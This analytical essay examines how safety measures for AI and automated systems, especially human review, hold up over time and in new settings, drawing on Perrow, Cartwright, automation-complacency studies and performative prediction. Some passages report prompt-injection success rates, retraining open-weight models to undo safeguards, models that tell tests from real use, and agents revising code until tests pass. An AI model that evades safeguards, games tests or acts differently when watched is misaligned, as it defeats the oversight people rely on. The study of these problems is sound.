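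Safety measures raise the same difficulty. Suppose audits work best in agencies where a named person must respond to each finding. Other agencies should copy this practice if it works by making someone responsible, but copying it will achieve little if it is only a sign of a well-run agency.

General tendencies can also explain too much. A researcher could say that a reviewer approved a wrong penalty because people trust machines that are usually right. If the reviewer had instead refused a correct penalty, the researcher could have said that people lose trust in machines after seeing them make mistakes. Cartwright rejects such "just-so stories" unless researchers have established ways to decide when an explanation applies.

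But she treats these tendencies as tools for explaining particular cases, and does not think the remedy is to turn each one into a precise, true statement. They are credible when they belong to a large, connected body of measures, case studies, statistical tests and other work that researchers can check against each other. Research on peace between democracies includes thousands of studies and perhaps a hundred definitions of democracy. Research on AI incidents has much less work to check a loose claim against, so there is more reason to insist on claims that a few well-documented cases could refute.

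### Normal accident theory

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published it in 1984 as *Normal Accidents*. He argues that small failures sometimes interact in ways that nobody anticipated, get past the safeguards and confuse the operators. The theory gives two conditions for such accidents, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents* defines interactive complexity as the potential for unfamiliar, unplanned or unexpected interactions between a system's components. Tight coupling means that a failure in one part spreads quickly to others and leaves little time to stop it.

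An AI agent might misread a delivery date, leading a second agent to cancel the order and a third to mistake the cancellation for fraud and freeze the customer's account. Nobody can intervene if all this takes seconds, but an overnight wait before each step gives someone a chance to notice.

Perrow argues that a system with both conditions will eventually have an accident of this kind, however well people run it. He calls such accidents "normal" because they are inevitable in such a system, even if they are rare.

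The theory does exclude some disasters. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that Perrow later concluded that the Bhopal chemical leak, the Challenger explosion and the Chernobyl meltdown were caused by serious managerial failures and were not inevitable consequences of the technology.

His claim of inevitability is harder to test because it has no time limit. If a plant has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year, it has an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰) of running for 20 years without one, so such a record would hardly count against the theory. The chance that 15 such plants would all run for 20 years without a serious accident is only 5 per cent. If they did, it would be reasonable to doubt the 1 per cent figure but not to reject the theory, because it does not specify a rate. A more testable version would say that systems with both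 conditions have more accidents per year of operation than similar systems with only one.

### The high-reliability reply

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control centres and nuclear plants that have consistently avoided catastrophe, attribute this record to how people work. The organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe list five habits: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, attention to day-to-day operations, commitment to resilience, and deference to whoever has the relevant expertise.

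These good records do not refute Perrow, because he expects accidents to be rare. He also thought that better organisation and technology had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled, so its record fits his theory too. The two sides disagree most clearly about systems that remain complex and tightly coupled, where, if Perrow is right, good habits can at best postpone an accident.

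The high-reliability account can also become untestable. If an organisation earns the label through its safety record and loses it after an accident, no accident can count as evidence against the account. To test it, observers would need to rate organisations on the five habits without knowing their safety records, then compare accident rates among those that use similar technology.

### Measuring complexity and coupling

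Perrow used his own judgement to place industries on a chart of complexity and coupling. Sammarco, in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, notes criticism that Perrow's theory has imprecise definitions and no criteria for quantifying complexity. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory applies to very few accidents, and that its concepts are too ill-defined to make clear which ones.

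The objection about definitions is more serious. A middle-range theory can cover few cases and still be useful if researchers can tell which cases those are. Hopkins also argues that attempts to expand the theory with ideas about power and interest groups in effect replace it with a different one.

Cartwright's account of measurement suggests that a solution would require researchers to decide what belongs to a concept, choose a suitable scale, and set out a procedure for assigning values. For example, they could define coupling as the time between the first detectable failure and serious harm, divided by the time people need to intervene. A ratio below 1 would count as tight coupling, and researchers could get the times from system logs.

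On this measure, the Australian job-seeker software was tightly coupled, because it cancelled payments immediately. But its steps followed one another in a simple sequence, so it lacked interactive complexity. The Hugging Face incident had plenty of unexpected interaction, because agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to cooperate. But two weeks passed between the relevant alert in June and the attack, far longer than staff needed to stop the run. Neither incident had both properties, so neither would count as a normal accident. A researcher who measured the time from a later point in the Hugging Face case might disagree, so researchers would have to choose the starting point before looking at the incidents.

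### Applications to AI

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports Maas's (2018) argument that AI systems are prone to normal accidents. Maas cites their complexity, opacity and speed, along with designers' competing objectives and the race between developers. Opacity and speed are close to Perrow's two conditions. Competition between developers is a different kind of cause, because it might make even a simple, slow product unsafe.

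*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes the more testable claim that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe as a group, because interacting agents can amplify one another's failures or produce new ones together. An evaluator could test this by running the same agents separately and then together, and comparing the failures.

Several recent papers use Perrow's work more broadly. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on it to argue that accidents arise from combinations of causes, and criticises approaches to AI that confuse safety with better functionality. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) places Perrow in the same tradition as Diane Vaughan, who studied how NASA came to accept warning signs before the Challenger disaster. But the two theories lead to different advice. If managers have gradually accepted unsafe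 practices, as Vaughan describes, better management could prevent an accident, whereas Perrow's theory implies that a complex, tightly coupled system needs a different design.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious, and points out that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to an AI deployment must describe the relevant interactions rather than just call the model "complex".

Researchers have also applied high-reliability ideas to AI. Dietterich (2018) argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that in high-risk uses, people and AI must together function as a high-reliability organisation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares its proposed rules for researchers with Weick and Sutcliffe's principles.

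*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) goes further and claims that a software architecture embodies all five habits. It equates deference to expertise with combining several "expert" opinions by consensus. In an organisation, this habit means letting the person who knows most about a problem decide, even if more senior people disagree. A consensus could overrule that person. The design may still reduce errors, but evidence about people in control rooms gives little reason to expect it to.

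Perrow's theory is most useful for AI when it helps distinguish between safety measures. He argues that extra warnings and safeguards can add complexity and so create new kinds of accident, according to Princeton University Press's summary of his book *Normal Accidents*. Making software wait for a human decision loosens coupling, whereas adding a second automated monitor that can also change the system's behaviour introduces more interactions. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) claims that decentralising a system loosens its coupling but increases its complexity, while centralising it does the reverse, so a designer may not be able to reduce both at once.

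### Tests for a good level

A claim at a useful level of generality should rule something out, name conditions that people can observe, and hold in cases that its author did not use to construct it. The findings about audits could lead to a draft such as this:

> This claim applies to public agencies that check an automated system because outsiders demand it (S). If nobody has to respond to the findings by a set date, and acting on them would make managers miss their targets (C), the check (I) tends to continue without changing how the agency uses the system (O). Managers can satisfy the outside demand by showing that the check took place (M). The draft uses studies available by March 2024 (T).

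If agencies that met these conditions often changed or suspended their systems because of a check, that would count against the claim. Since the claim describes only a tendency, the researcher should decide beforehand how many such agencies would make her abandon it.

Observers could check the draft's conditions by looking for a deadline in the agency's procedures and comparing the cost of a likely correction with the managers' targets. They could not check a condition such as "a poor safety culture" without more specific criteria. Normal accident theory has this weakness, although it does rule out some accidents.

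For the third test, a researcher with records from ten agencies could draft the claim from five and test it on the other five. If all ten cases involve audits, success would support a claim about audits but provide little evidence about ethics boards or human review. A pass is informative only if the claim could have failed, and "context matters" would pass with any cases. If the draft held for audits but failed for ethics boards, the researcher should either restrict it to audits or add a condition that explains the difference and test the revised claim on new cases.

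## How systems, users and organisations change after a measure is introduced

A claim that passes a test on new cases can still become false later. Michigan's agency used one fraud program for almost two years, but a company that sells an AI agent may change it several times in that period. The agent's users, operators and attackers also change their behaviour. An adaptation is any such change that alters what a safety measure does. Some adaptations would have happened without the measure, but others are reactions to it. For example, a manager might stop telephoning claimants because a reviewer now checks each case.

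### Providers update the model

Retraining a model for one purpose may also change its behaviour elsewhere. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers had trained them further to write insecure computer code. This was an experiment, not a product update, but it suggests that developers who test only the behaviour they meant to change could miss new faults.

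Improvements can have side effects as well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a finding that work on models' reasoning made "tool hallucination" worse. An agent with this fault might make up a tool or misreport what a real one returned. Testing each update helps, but models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

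An update can also change which errors human reviewers have to find. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, 60 of them obvious and 40 subtle. Reviewers catch 95 per cent of the obvious errors and 40 per cent of the subtle ones, so they miss 3 + 24 = 27. An update then removes 50 of the obvious errors. The system now makes half as many errors, but reviewers miss 0.5 + 24 = 24.5, only 9 per cent fewer than before.

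Sometimes the provider changes the safety measure itself. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, used to ask users by default to approve its actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August an automated check would replace those requests in new sessions on most individual and team plans, unless the user had chosen another setting. A July study of how people review Claude Code's commands would therefore no longer have described the default on those plans by September.

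### Users learn how far to rely on the system

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, but must still step in when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect on the people who oversee them.

Researchers have more than one explanation for automation complacency, a decline in how well people monitor an automated system. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that it occurs when people have several tasks and their manual work competes with the automated system for attention. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that people's capacity for attention shrinks when they have too little to do. An agency that accepted the first explanation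 would relieve its reviewers of other duties, whereas one that accepted the second might give them more to do. Both explanations could be right at different workloads.

One remedy is to return control to the operator from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes this as well supported by experiments. For example, a benefits agency could have officers decide some cases before they see the system's proposal.

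*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than people can review their actions. Repeated approval requests tire reviewers until they approve by reflex, possibly long before anything visibly goes wrong.

Anthropic's figures on Claude Code are consistent with this. Users approved 97 per cent of requests to run commands and similar actions. A careful reviewer might do the same if nearly all the commands were safe, so the rate alone is weak evidence. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, so they do not approve everything, but they may have rejected plans for many reasons besides safety.

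Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they risked less than ordinary users. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the fastest to click, in which case the decline would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic used the results to justify its switch to automated checks, so an independent study would be more persuasive.

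Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary.

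That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of safety checks. Users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the finding less favourably, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The comparison also may not show individuals changing. Someone who completes 750 sessions within a few months of signing up is an unusual customer, and may have preferred to skip approvals from the start.

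Neither of Anthropic's studies measured whether users noticed mistakes in the agent's finished work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 programmers, who each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

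Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a result. They submitted the other 43 solutions with the defect still present, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at four or five out of five. Reviewers' confidence is therefore a bad way to judge whether review is working. Time spent was more informative, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not.

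A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the 11 tasks came from six people. Participants also did no better overall after a visible failure than before one.

The programmers improved after seeing how their first three solutions performed. They fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round (28 per cent) and 18 of 35 in the second (51 per cent). Practice may explain part of the gain, since everyone received the results, leaving no comparison group. Still, the improvement suggests that reviewers are less likely to become complacent if they learn which errors they missed. Airports similarly insert images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans and then tell screeners whether they spotted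 them.

### When less checking cancels an improvement

Suppose a system errs in 10 per cent of cases, users check 80 per cent of its outputs, and they catch 90 per cent of the errors in the outputs they check. The provider then cuts the error rate to 5 per cent, but users come to trust the system and check only 30 per cent of outputs.

| Per 1,000 cases | Before the update | After, with the same checking | After, with less checking |
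|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Share of outputs checked | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 72 | 36 | 13.5 |
| Errors missed | 28 | 14 | 36.5 |

If *e* is the error rate, *c* the share of outputs checked and *d* the share of errors that a check catches, the number missed is

1,000 × *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*).

To find where the improvement disappears, set the number missed after the update equal to the 28 missed before it:

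50 × (1 − 0.9*c*) = 28, so *c* = 49%.

If people check less than about 49 per cent of outputs, the better system lets more errors through than the old one. The formula assumes that unchecked outputs are as likely to be wrong as checked ones. If users focus their checks on the riskiest cases, they can check less without missing as many errors as the formula predicts.

Users have an understandable reason to check less, since a hundred checks now find four or five errors instead of nine. The problem may also be hard to see in the agency's records. A manager who counts only the errors that reviewers catch would see a fall from 72 to 13.5 and might conclude that the system had improved by 81 per cent.

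Anthropic's figures on experienced users give a rough idea of how large such a change could be. If sessions without approval count as unchecked outputs, the share checked falls from about 80 per cent to just under 60. At 60 per cent, 23 errors get through, still fewer than the original 28. But if each check also caught less than 73 per cent of errors instead of 90, the improvement would vanish.

Checking less is sometimes the right decision. In the example, users make 500 fewer checks per 1,000 cases and miss 8.5 more errors than with the old system. That may be a good trade if the errors are spelling mistakes, but probably not if they are wrongly cancelled welfare payments.

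Risk compensation is the theory that people respond to greater safety by taking more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to mandatory safety features in cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the lives saved. In an experiment in Munich in the 1980s, drivers of taxis with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and had about as many accidents as drivers of taxis without them. But in 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that American seat-belt laws saved lives, and they found no significant sign that drivers had become more reckless.

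This disputed evidence does not show that people always cancel out a safety improvement, and compensation can be partial. In the worked example, users would cancel out the whole improvement if their checking rate fell to 49 per cent. At 60 per cent, the measure would still prevent 5 of the 14 additional errors it would have prevented if users had checked as much as before. Compensation seems more likely with AI agents than with seat belts, because a user who skips a check saves time immediately, whereas a driver wearing a seat belt saves time only by driving faster.

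### Operators meet the target or let margins erode

Operators, the organisations that run a system, often need a number to show that a safety measure is working. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

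Suppose a benefits agency notices that offices where officers refuse more penalties make fewer mistakes. These officers make fewer mistakes because they can see payslips. In one such office, 100 of 1,000 proposed penalties are wrong, and officers refuse 90 of the wrong ones. The agency then orders every office to refuse 9 per cent of penalties. An office with the same caseload but no payslips can comply by refusing 90 cases at random, which on average stops 9 wrong penalties and 81 correct ones. Both offices report the same refusal rate, but the office without payslips issues 91 wrong penalties on average, compared with 10 in the other.

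The second office has changed its decisions, so this is more than symbolic compliance. It can happen without anyone cheating, because officers under pressure to meet the target may sincerely persuade themselves that the weakest-looking cases are wrong. The agency would do better to re-examine a random sample of the penalties it issues and judge offices by the share that are wrong.

Software tests can become targets in the same way. A passing test is good evidence that code works if the programmer wrote the code without aiming at that test, but weaker evidence if an agent kept revising the code until the test passed. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it had passed its tests, so developers may rely on a passing test most when it is weaker evidence.

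The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a slower process in 1997. He pictured an organisation working inside a set of boundaries, beyond which it would go bankrupt, overload its staff or have an accident. Managers try to cut costs and staff to save effort, and both pressures tend to push the work towards the accident boundary. Nobody knows exactly where that boundary is, and each shortcut seems safe because the previous one did no harm.

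Rasmussen warned that several layers of protection can hide this drift, because when people start to neglect one layer, the others usually still prevent an accident. Many AI developers now rely on layers of protection, a strategy called defence in depth. Suppose three independent safeguards each stop 90 per cent of dangerous actions, so that one in 1,000 gets through all three. If staff stop operating one safeguard, one in 100 gets through. An organisation with 100 dangerous actions a year would go from one accident every ten years to one a year, on average. It could easily go many months without noticing that its risk had risen tenfold.

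The settings Claude Code users choose look like an early stage of such drift. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of its command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. According to Anthropic, the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Each rule spares the user an interruption, and usually nothing bad follows. Users are giving up a margin of safety, but these figures do not measure how many accidents result.

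### Attackers respond

Attackers look for the cases that a safety measure handles worst, so a measure's average performance can overstate the protection it gives. Suppose reviewers catch 90 per cent of false documents overall but none of those in a language they cannot read. A fraudster who learns this will write all his documents in that language, and the reviewers will catch none of them.

Bengio and colleagues found that developers had become somewhat better at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. But an attacker who had ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. If the attempts were independent, a safeguard that stopped 93.3 per cent of single attempts would produce this result, because 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. An attacker who learns from each refusal should succeed more often than one whose attempts are independent.

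A safeguard that blocks every attack on a fixed list may still do poorly against new ones. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers asked the public to attack AI models and collected more than 60,000 successful prompt injections, which no developer could have listed in full beforehand.

Attackers can modify an open-weight model directly, because anyone can download and retrain it. Researchers have retrained such models on fewer than 100 examples and thereby reversed techniques meant to remove harmful knowledge. The developer cannot recall copies already downloaded, so a claim about how well a safeguard works would apply only to unmodified copies.

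### Forecasting from data that the measure will change

The Lucas critique, made by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, explains why past data can mislead a government about the effects of a new policy. Economists had been predicting those effects from historical relationships, such as the one between inflation and unemployment. Lucas pointed out that these relationships depended on what people expected under the old policy. A new policy would change those expectations, which would change the relationships too.

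Suppose a benefits agency issues 100 wrong penalties a month and claimants successfully contest half of them, so 50 stand. The agency plans to introduce a review that will catch 40 of the 100. Its analysts assume claimants will still successfully contest half of the remaining 60, and predict that 30 will stand. But claimants who know that an officer has checked their case may assume the penalty is correct. If they successfully contest only a fifth of the 60, 48 will stand, and the review will prevent 2 lasting mistakes a month instead of the predicted 20.

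Lucas wanted economists to base forecasts on things that a policy would not change, such as what people want and what they can do. For the agency, that would mean finding out why claimants contest a penalty before assuming that they will keep doing so.

A similar problem arises when a model's predictions affect the data that developers later use to retrain it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

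Suppose a model predicts how many fraud cases an agency will record per 1,000 claimants in a district. The agency sends more inspectors to districts with high predictions, and the inspectors find cases that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. If *θ* is the prediction, the number of recorded cases is

20 + 0.5*θ*.

If the first prediction is 60, the agency records 50 cases. The developer retrains the model on this result, so it next predicts 50 and the agency records 45. Further rounds give 42.5, then 41.25, and the predictions approach 40. At 40, the prediction matches the data it helps produce, since 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40.

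This is a stable point, which means that the model is already the best fit to the data that result from using it, so retraining would not change it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Here *ε* is the sensitivity, or how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The other two terms describe the loss, the function that scores the model's errors. Strong convexity, *γ*, is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a high value means the loss rises steeply as the model moves away from its best fit. Smoothness, *β*, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change.

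In the fraud example, the sensitivity is 0.5. If the developer uses squared error as the loss, *γ* and *β* both equal 2, so the limit is 1 and retraining converges. If each unit of prediction instead added 1.2 recorded cases, the sensitivity would exceed the limit and the predictions would rise from 60 to 92, then 130, then 176. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the guarantee also no longer holds if the loss lacks either required property.

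Repeated retraining can also fail to settle on a stable model. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 after a high prediction and 1 after a low one, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. A manager could cause a similar cycle by cancelling review whenever a model predicts few errors and restoring it whenever the model predicts many.

A stable point can be a bad one. In the fraud example, half of the 40 recorded cases appear only because of the extra inspections, and a district with fewer inspectors might have just as much fraud. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable point is the worst possible model, judged by its errors on the data it produces. Retraining converges to that model when the sensitivity is between half the limit and the limit.

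The theorem also assumes that people react to a given model in the same way whenever it is deployed. Users who become complacent and attackers who learn from failed attempts violate this assumption. The theorem therefore suits a fixed rule for assigning inspectors better than it suits human review, where reviewers may scrutinise the same model less in its second year than in its first.

Pilot studies are vulnerable to a related problem. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) examines how well a model's results among its current users carry over to a wider population when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, the current users make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. The paper also shows that the more a model changes the world, the harder it is to learn about the world from the results.

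Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop that affects oversight. Developers commonly train models on human feedback. If tired users approve an agent's actions without reading them and the developer treats those approvals as a sign of quality, training will reward the agent for actions that users didn't check.

### Whether lessons from incidents expire too quickly

One view is that AI changes too fast for people to learn much from old incidents. By the time investigators explain a failure, the provider may have replaced the model and the operator may have rewritten its procedures. The opposing view is that the most useful lessons concern incentives and attention, which change much more slowly than models.

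Some details go out of date within months. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of Claude Code's longest turns (those at the 99.9th percentile) nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. A company that had scheduled human checks around the shorter turns would have had to reconsider them. Specific technical defences are also likely to stop working early, because attackers are trying to defeat them.

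However, researchers have found similar problems with attention in very different technologies. Bainbridge described them in industrial automation more than 40 years ago, and the 2026 experiments with coding agents also found that people often miss errors in work they are supposed to supervise. Anthropic's data on long turns provide some support too. The longest turns grew gradually and did not jump in length when the company released new models, which suggests that the increase came partly from users' growing trust and ambition. But Anthropic was also improving the product continuously, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

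The older research helps to predict the direction of a change but says little about its size. Nobody could have predicted from studies of control rooms that testers would refuse 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, and that figure may be wrong for the next agent. Even the predicted direction can be wrong if a claim leaves out its conditions. For example, the claim that people check less as they gain experience does not fit the programmers who found more defects after seeing their results. A better claim is that people tend to check less carefully if they rarely see the system fail and do not learn about the errors they miss. Experimenters could test this on any new agent by telling only half of the reviewers about their mistakes.

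A lesson can also stop being relevant while remaining true. The finding that people grow tired of approving commands stopped applying to sessions where Anthropic replaced approval requests with an automated check, but it would apply again if Anthropic reversed the change. A new model that broke the link between repeated approvals and fatigue would be a counterexample to the finding.

The objection that lessons expire therefore applies more strongly to precise figures and particular technical defences than to explanations of why people stop checking, or why an organisation meets a target without achieving its purpose. The mechanism in the draft regularity about human review is an officer comparing the system's finding with independent evidence. A new model is unlikely to change that, but an officer who has seen hundreds of correct findings may stop opening the payslips. The draft therefore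 also needs the condition that officers regularly find out which errors they missed.

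## Applying a regularity to a new deployment and revising it

An agency about to deploy a new system cannot yet observe what effect human review will have. It has to predict the effect from places that have already tried review, and those places had different officers, software and claimants. The agency's own past results raise a similar problem, because the system may have changed since.

### Why "it worked there" is not enough

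*Will This Policy Work for You?* (Cartwright, 2012) separates three claims that researchers often confuse: that a measure works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A good trial establishes only the first, and more trials help less than one might expect. Cartwright (2011) compares relying on repeated trials to predicting that the next swan will be white because every swan so far has been white. One good experiment can establish the charge of every electron, but the effects of a social measure often depend on local conditions.

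Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie set out the missing steps in a 2013 book for policymakers. Weinberger (2014), in *Evidence-Based Policy*, a review of the book of that name, breaks their argument into three premises:

- The measure produced the outcome somewhere.
- It can play the same causal role in the new setting.
- Its support factors are present there.

If all three are true, the measure will help at least some people in the new setting, though it could still do more harm than good overall.

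Cartwright's main example is a nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu, India, that taught mothers how to feed their children better and supplied extra food. World Bank evaluators credited it and other local nutrition programmes with half to three-quarters of the fall in malnutrition in the areas it covered. A project in Bangladesh copied the design. After six years, Save the Children UK found that caregivers in the project's areas had learned more about nutrition, but malnutrition was just as common in those areas as elsewhere.

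In rural Bangladesh, men did the shopping, and in many households the mother-in-law ran the kitchen. Families also often fed the child the project's food instead of the usual meal and gave that meal to someone else. Teaching mothers therefore could not play the same causal role as in Tamil Nadu, however good the lessons were.

A measure can also fail in a new place because a support factor is missing. Smaller classes improved reading scores in Tennessee but not in California, which had too few teachers and classrooms. They might have worked in California if the state had first hired more teachers and built more classrooms, whereas the Bangladesh project needed to teach different people.

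Weinberger objects that whether a measure can play the same role depends on how we describe it. "Educate the mother" fails in Bangladesh, but "educate whoever controls the food" may work in both places. But nobody could have chosen this description by looking at Tamil Nadu alone. "Educate whoever supervises the child" is equally general, fits Tamil Nadu as well if mothers do that there, and leads to different advice.

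In human review at a benefit office, one officer may hold the payslips and also have the power to refuse a penalty. When a company deploys an AI agent, the user who approves its plan can stop it, but the colleague who would spot the mistake may never see the plan. If the company copies the rule "ask the user", it may repeat the mistake made in Bangladesh. A better rule would be to ask someone who has independent evidence and can stop the action.

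### The support factors of human review

The cases and experiments described so far suggest the following list.

| Support factor | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|
| Evidence the system did not use | Michigan's investigators missed mistakes that came from averaged wages |
| Software that waits for the decision | Australian software cancelled payments before anyone had decided whether to |
| Freedom to refuse without punishment | Doctors who feared for their licences followed scores they distrusted |
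| Enough time | Some drivers got control back less than a second before a crash |
| Someone who watches the totals | Visa testers accepted software that flagged 97 per cent of recordings |
| News of missed errors | Programmers fixed more hidden defects after seeing their earlier results |

Reviewers also need to understand the system well enough to recognise a bad result. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, lists qualified staff among the law's requirements for high-risk systems, along with the authority and technical means to change a system or switch it off. A hospital could meet those requirements without giving its reviewers anything to check the system's output against.

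The list is more useful for ruling out review than for justifying it. An agency can expect review to fail if the software does not wait for it, but even when every factor is present, the agency still does not know how large the benefit will be. Weinberger makes this point about class sizes. A state may know that a programme needs teachers without knowing what will happen if it has enough to start but fewer per pupil than Tennessee had.

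### Carrying over the size of an effect

An average effect carries over to a new deployment only if the mix of conditions is the same, as in the example of the 100 benefit offices. Cartwright adds that a planner should not try to reproduce the old mix of support factors, since a better one may be available.

The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, show how to adjust for a different mix. They imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to use in New York, where people are older. The solution is to take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

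*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P*\*(*z*), summed over all values of *z*.

Here *y* is the outcome, do(*x*) means that someone imposes the measure, *z* is the characteristic that differs between the settings (such as age), and the asterisk marks the new setting. The effect in the new setting is the average of the effects at each value of *z* in the old setting, weighted by that value's share in the new one.

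Suppose review cuts harm by 60 per cent when the reviewers are trained and by 10 per cent when they are not. In an agency where 80 per cent of reviewers are trained, the predicted reduction is

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 per cent.

In an agency where 20 per cent are trained, it is

0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20 per cent.

If an agency of the second kind copied the first one's headline figure, it would expect two and a half times the benefit it should. The calculation assumes that trained and untrained reviewers handle equally harmful cases. If the 20 per cent of reviewers who are trained handle cases that account for half of the harm, the prediction becomes 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10, or 35 per cent.

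Pearl and Bareinboim prove that the formula is valid if *z* meets two conditions. First, *z* must capture every difference between the settings that affects the outcome once the measure is in place, so that people with the same *z* would respond alike in both settings, a condition they call S-admissibility. Second, *z* must describe people or cases before the measure starts, so that the measure cannot alter it.

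A proxy can break the first condition. Suppose the reduction in harm depends on reviewers' skill, and a training certificate is only a sign of that skill. Skilled reviewers cut harm by 70 per cent and unskilled ones by 10. In the old agency, five out of six certified reviewers were skilled, which gives the 60 per cent above. The new agency hands out certificates after a short video, and only half of its certified reviewers are skilled, so they cut harm by 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10, or 40 per cent. With 80 per cent of reviewers certified, the true reduction is 34 per cent rather than 50.

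The second condition fails if review changes *z*. Suppose the 60 and 10 per cent apply instead to officers with and without enough time per case. Before review, 80 per cent of officers have enough time. Review adds work, so the share falls to 20 per cent. An analyst who uses the earlier share predicts a 50 per cent reduction, but the actual reduction is 20 per cent. She needs the share under review, which she may have to learn from a pilot.

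No statistical test on the old data can confirm that *z* captures every relevant difference. Pearl and Bareinboim ask the analyst to draw a diagram of the causes and mark each one that might differ between the settings. Leaving a cause unmarked assumes that it works the same way in both. If she marks every cause, she can't carry any findings over to the new setting. They remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and the diagram at least makes the assumptions visible to critics.

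### The same office a year later

The same office at a later date is also a new setting. In a medical example from Pearl and Bareinboim, a drug trial finds that cholesterol predicts heart disease, so companies start selling products that lower cholesterol. A few years later, cholesterol levels in the same city have changed, and doctors have to work out the drug's effect again.

The formula can correct for some changes of this kind. In the earlier example of a model update, reviewers caught 95 per cent of obvious errors and 40 per cent of subtle ones. Before the update, 60 per cent of the errors were obvious, so reviewers caught 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 40, or 73 per cent of all errors. Afterwards only 20 per cent were obvious, and the same calculation gives 51 per cent. An agency could have predicted this drop by running the new model on a sample of cases and sorting its errors into obvious and subtle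 ones.

The prediction assumes that reviewers still catch each kind of error as often as they did before. If they have grown used to a reliable system and stopped opening the payslips, the catch rates of 95 and 40 per cent are also out of date. They then need to be measured again, because reweighting the old results cannot correct them.

### How much old evidence should count

New evidence is usually scarce after an update. Suppose reviewers caught 18 of 20 known errors before a model update and 4 of 8 after it. Pooling all the cases gives 22/28, or 79 per cent. Ignoring the old cases gives 4/8, or 50 per cent. An analyst who wants something in between can count each old case as a fraction *w* of a new one:

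estimated catch rate = (4 + 18*w*) / (8 + 20*w*).

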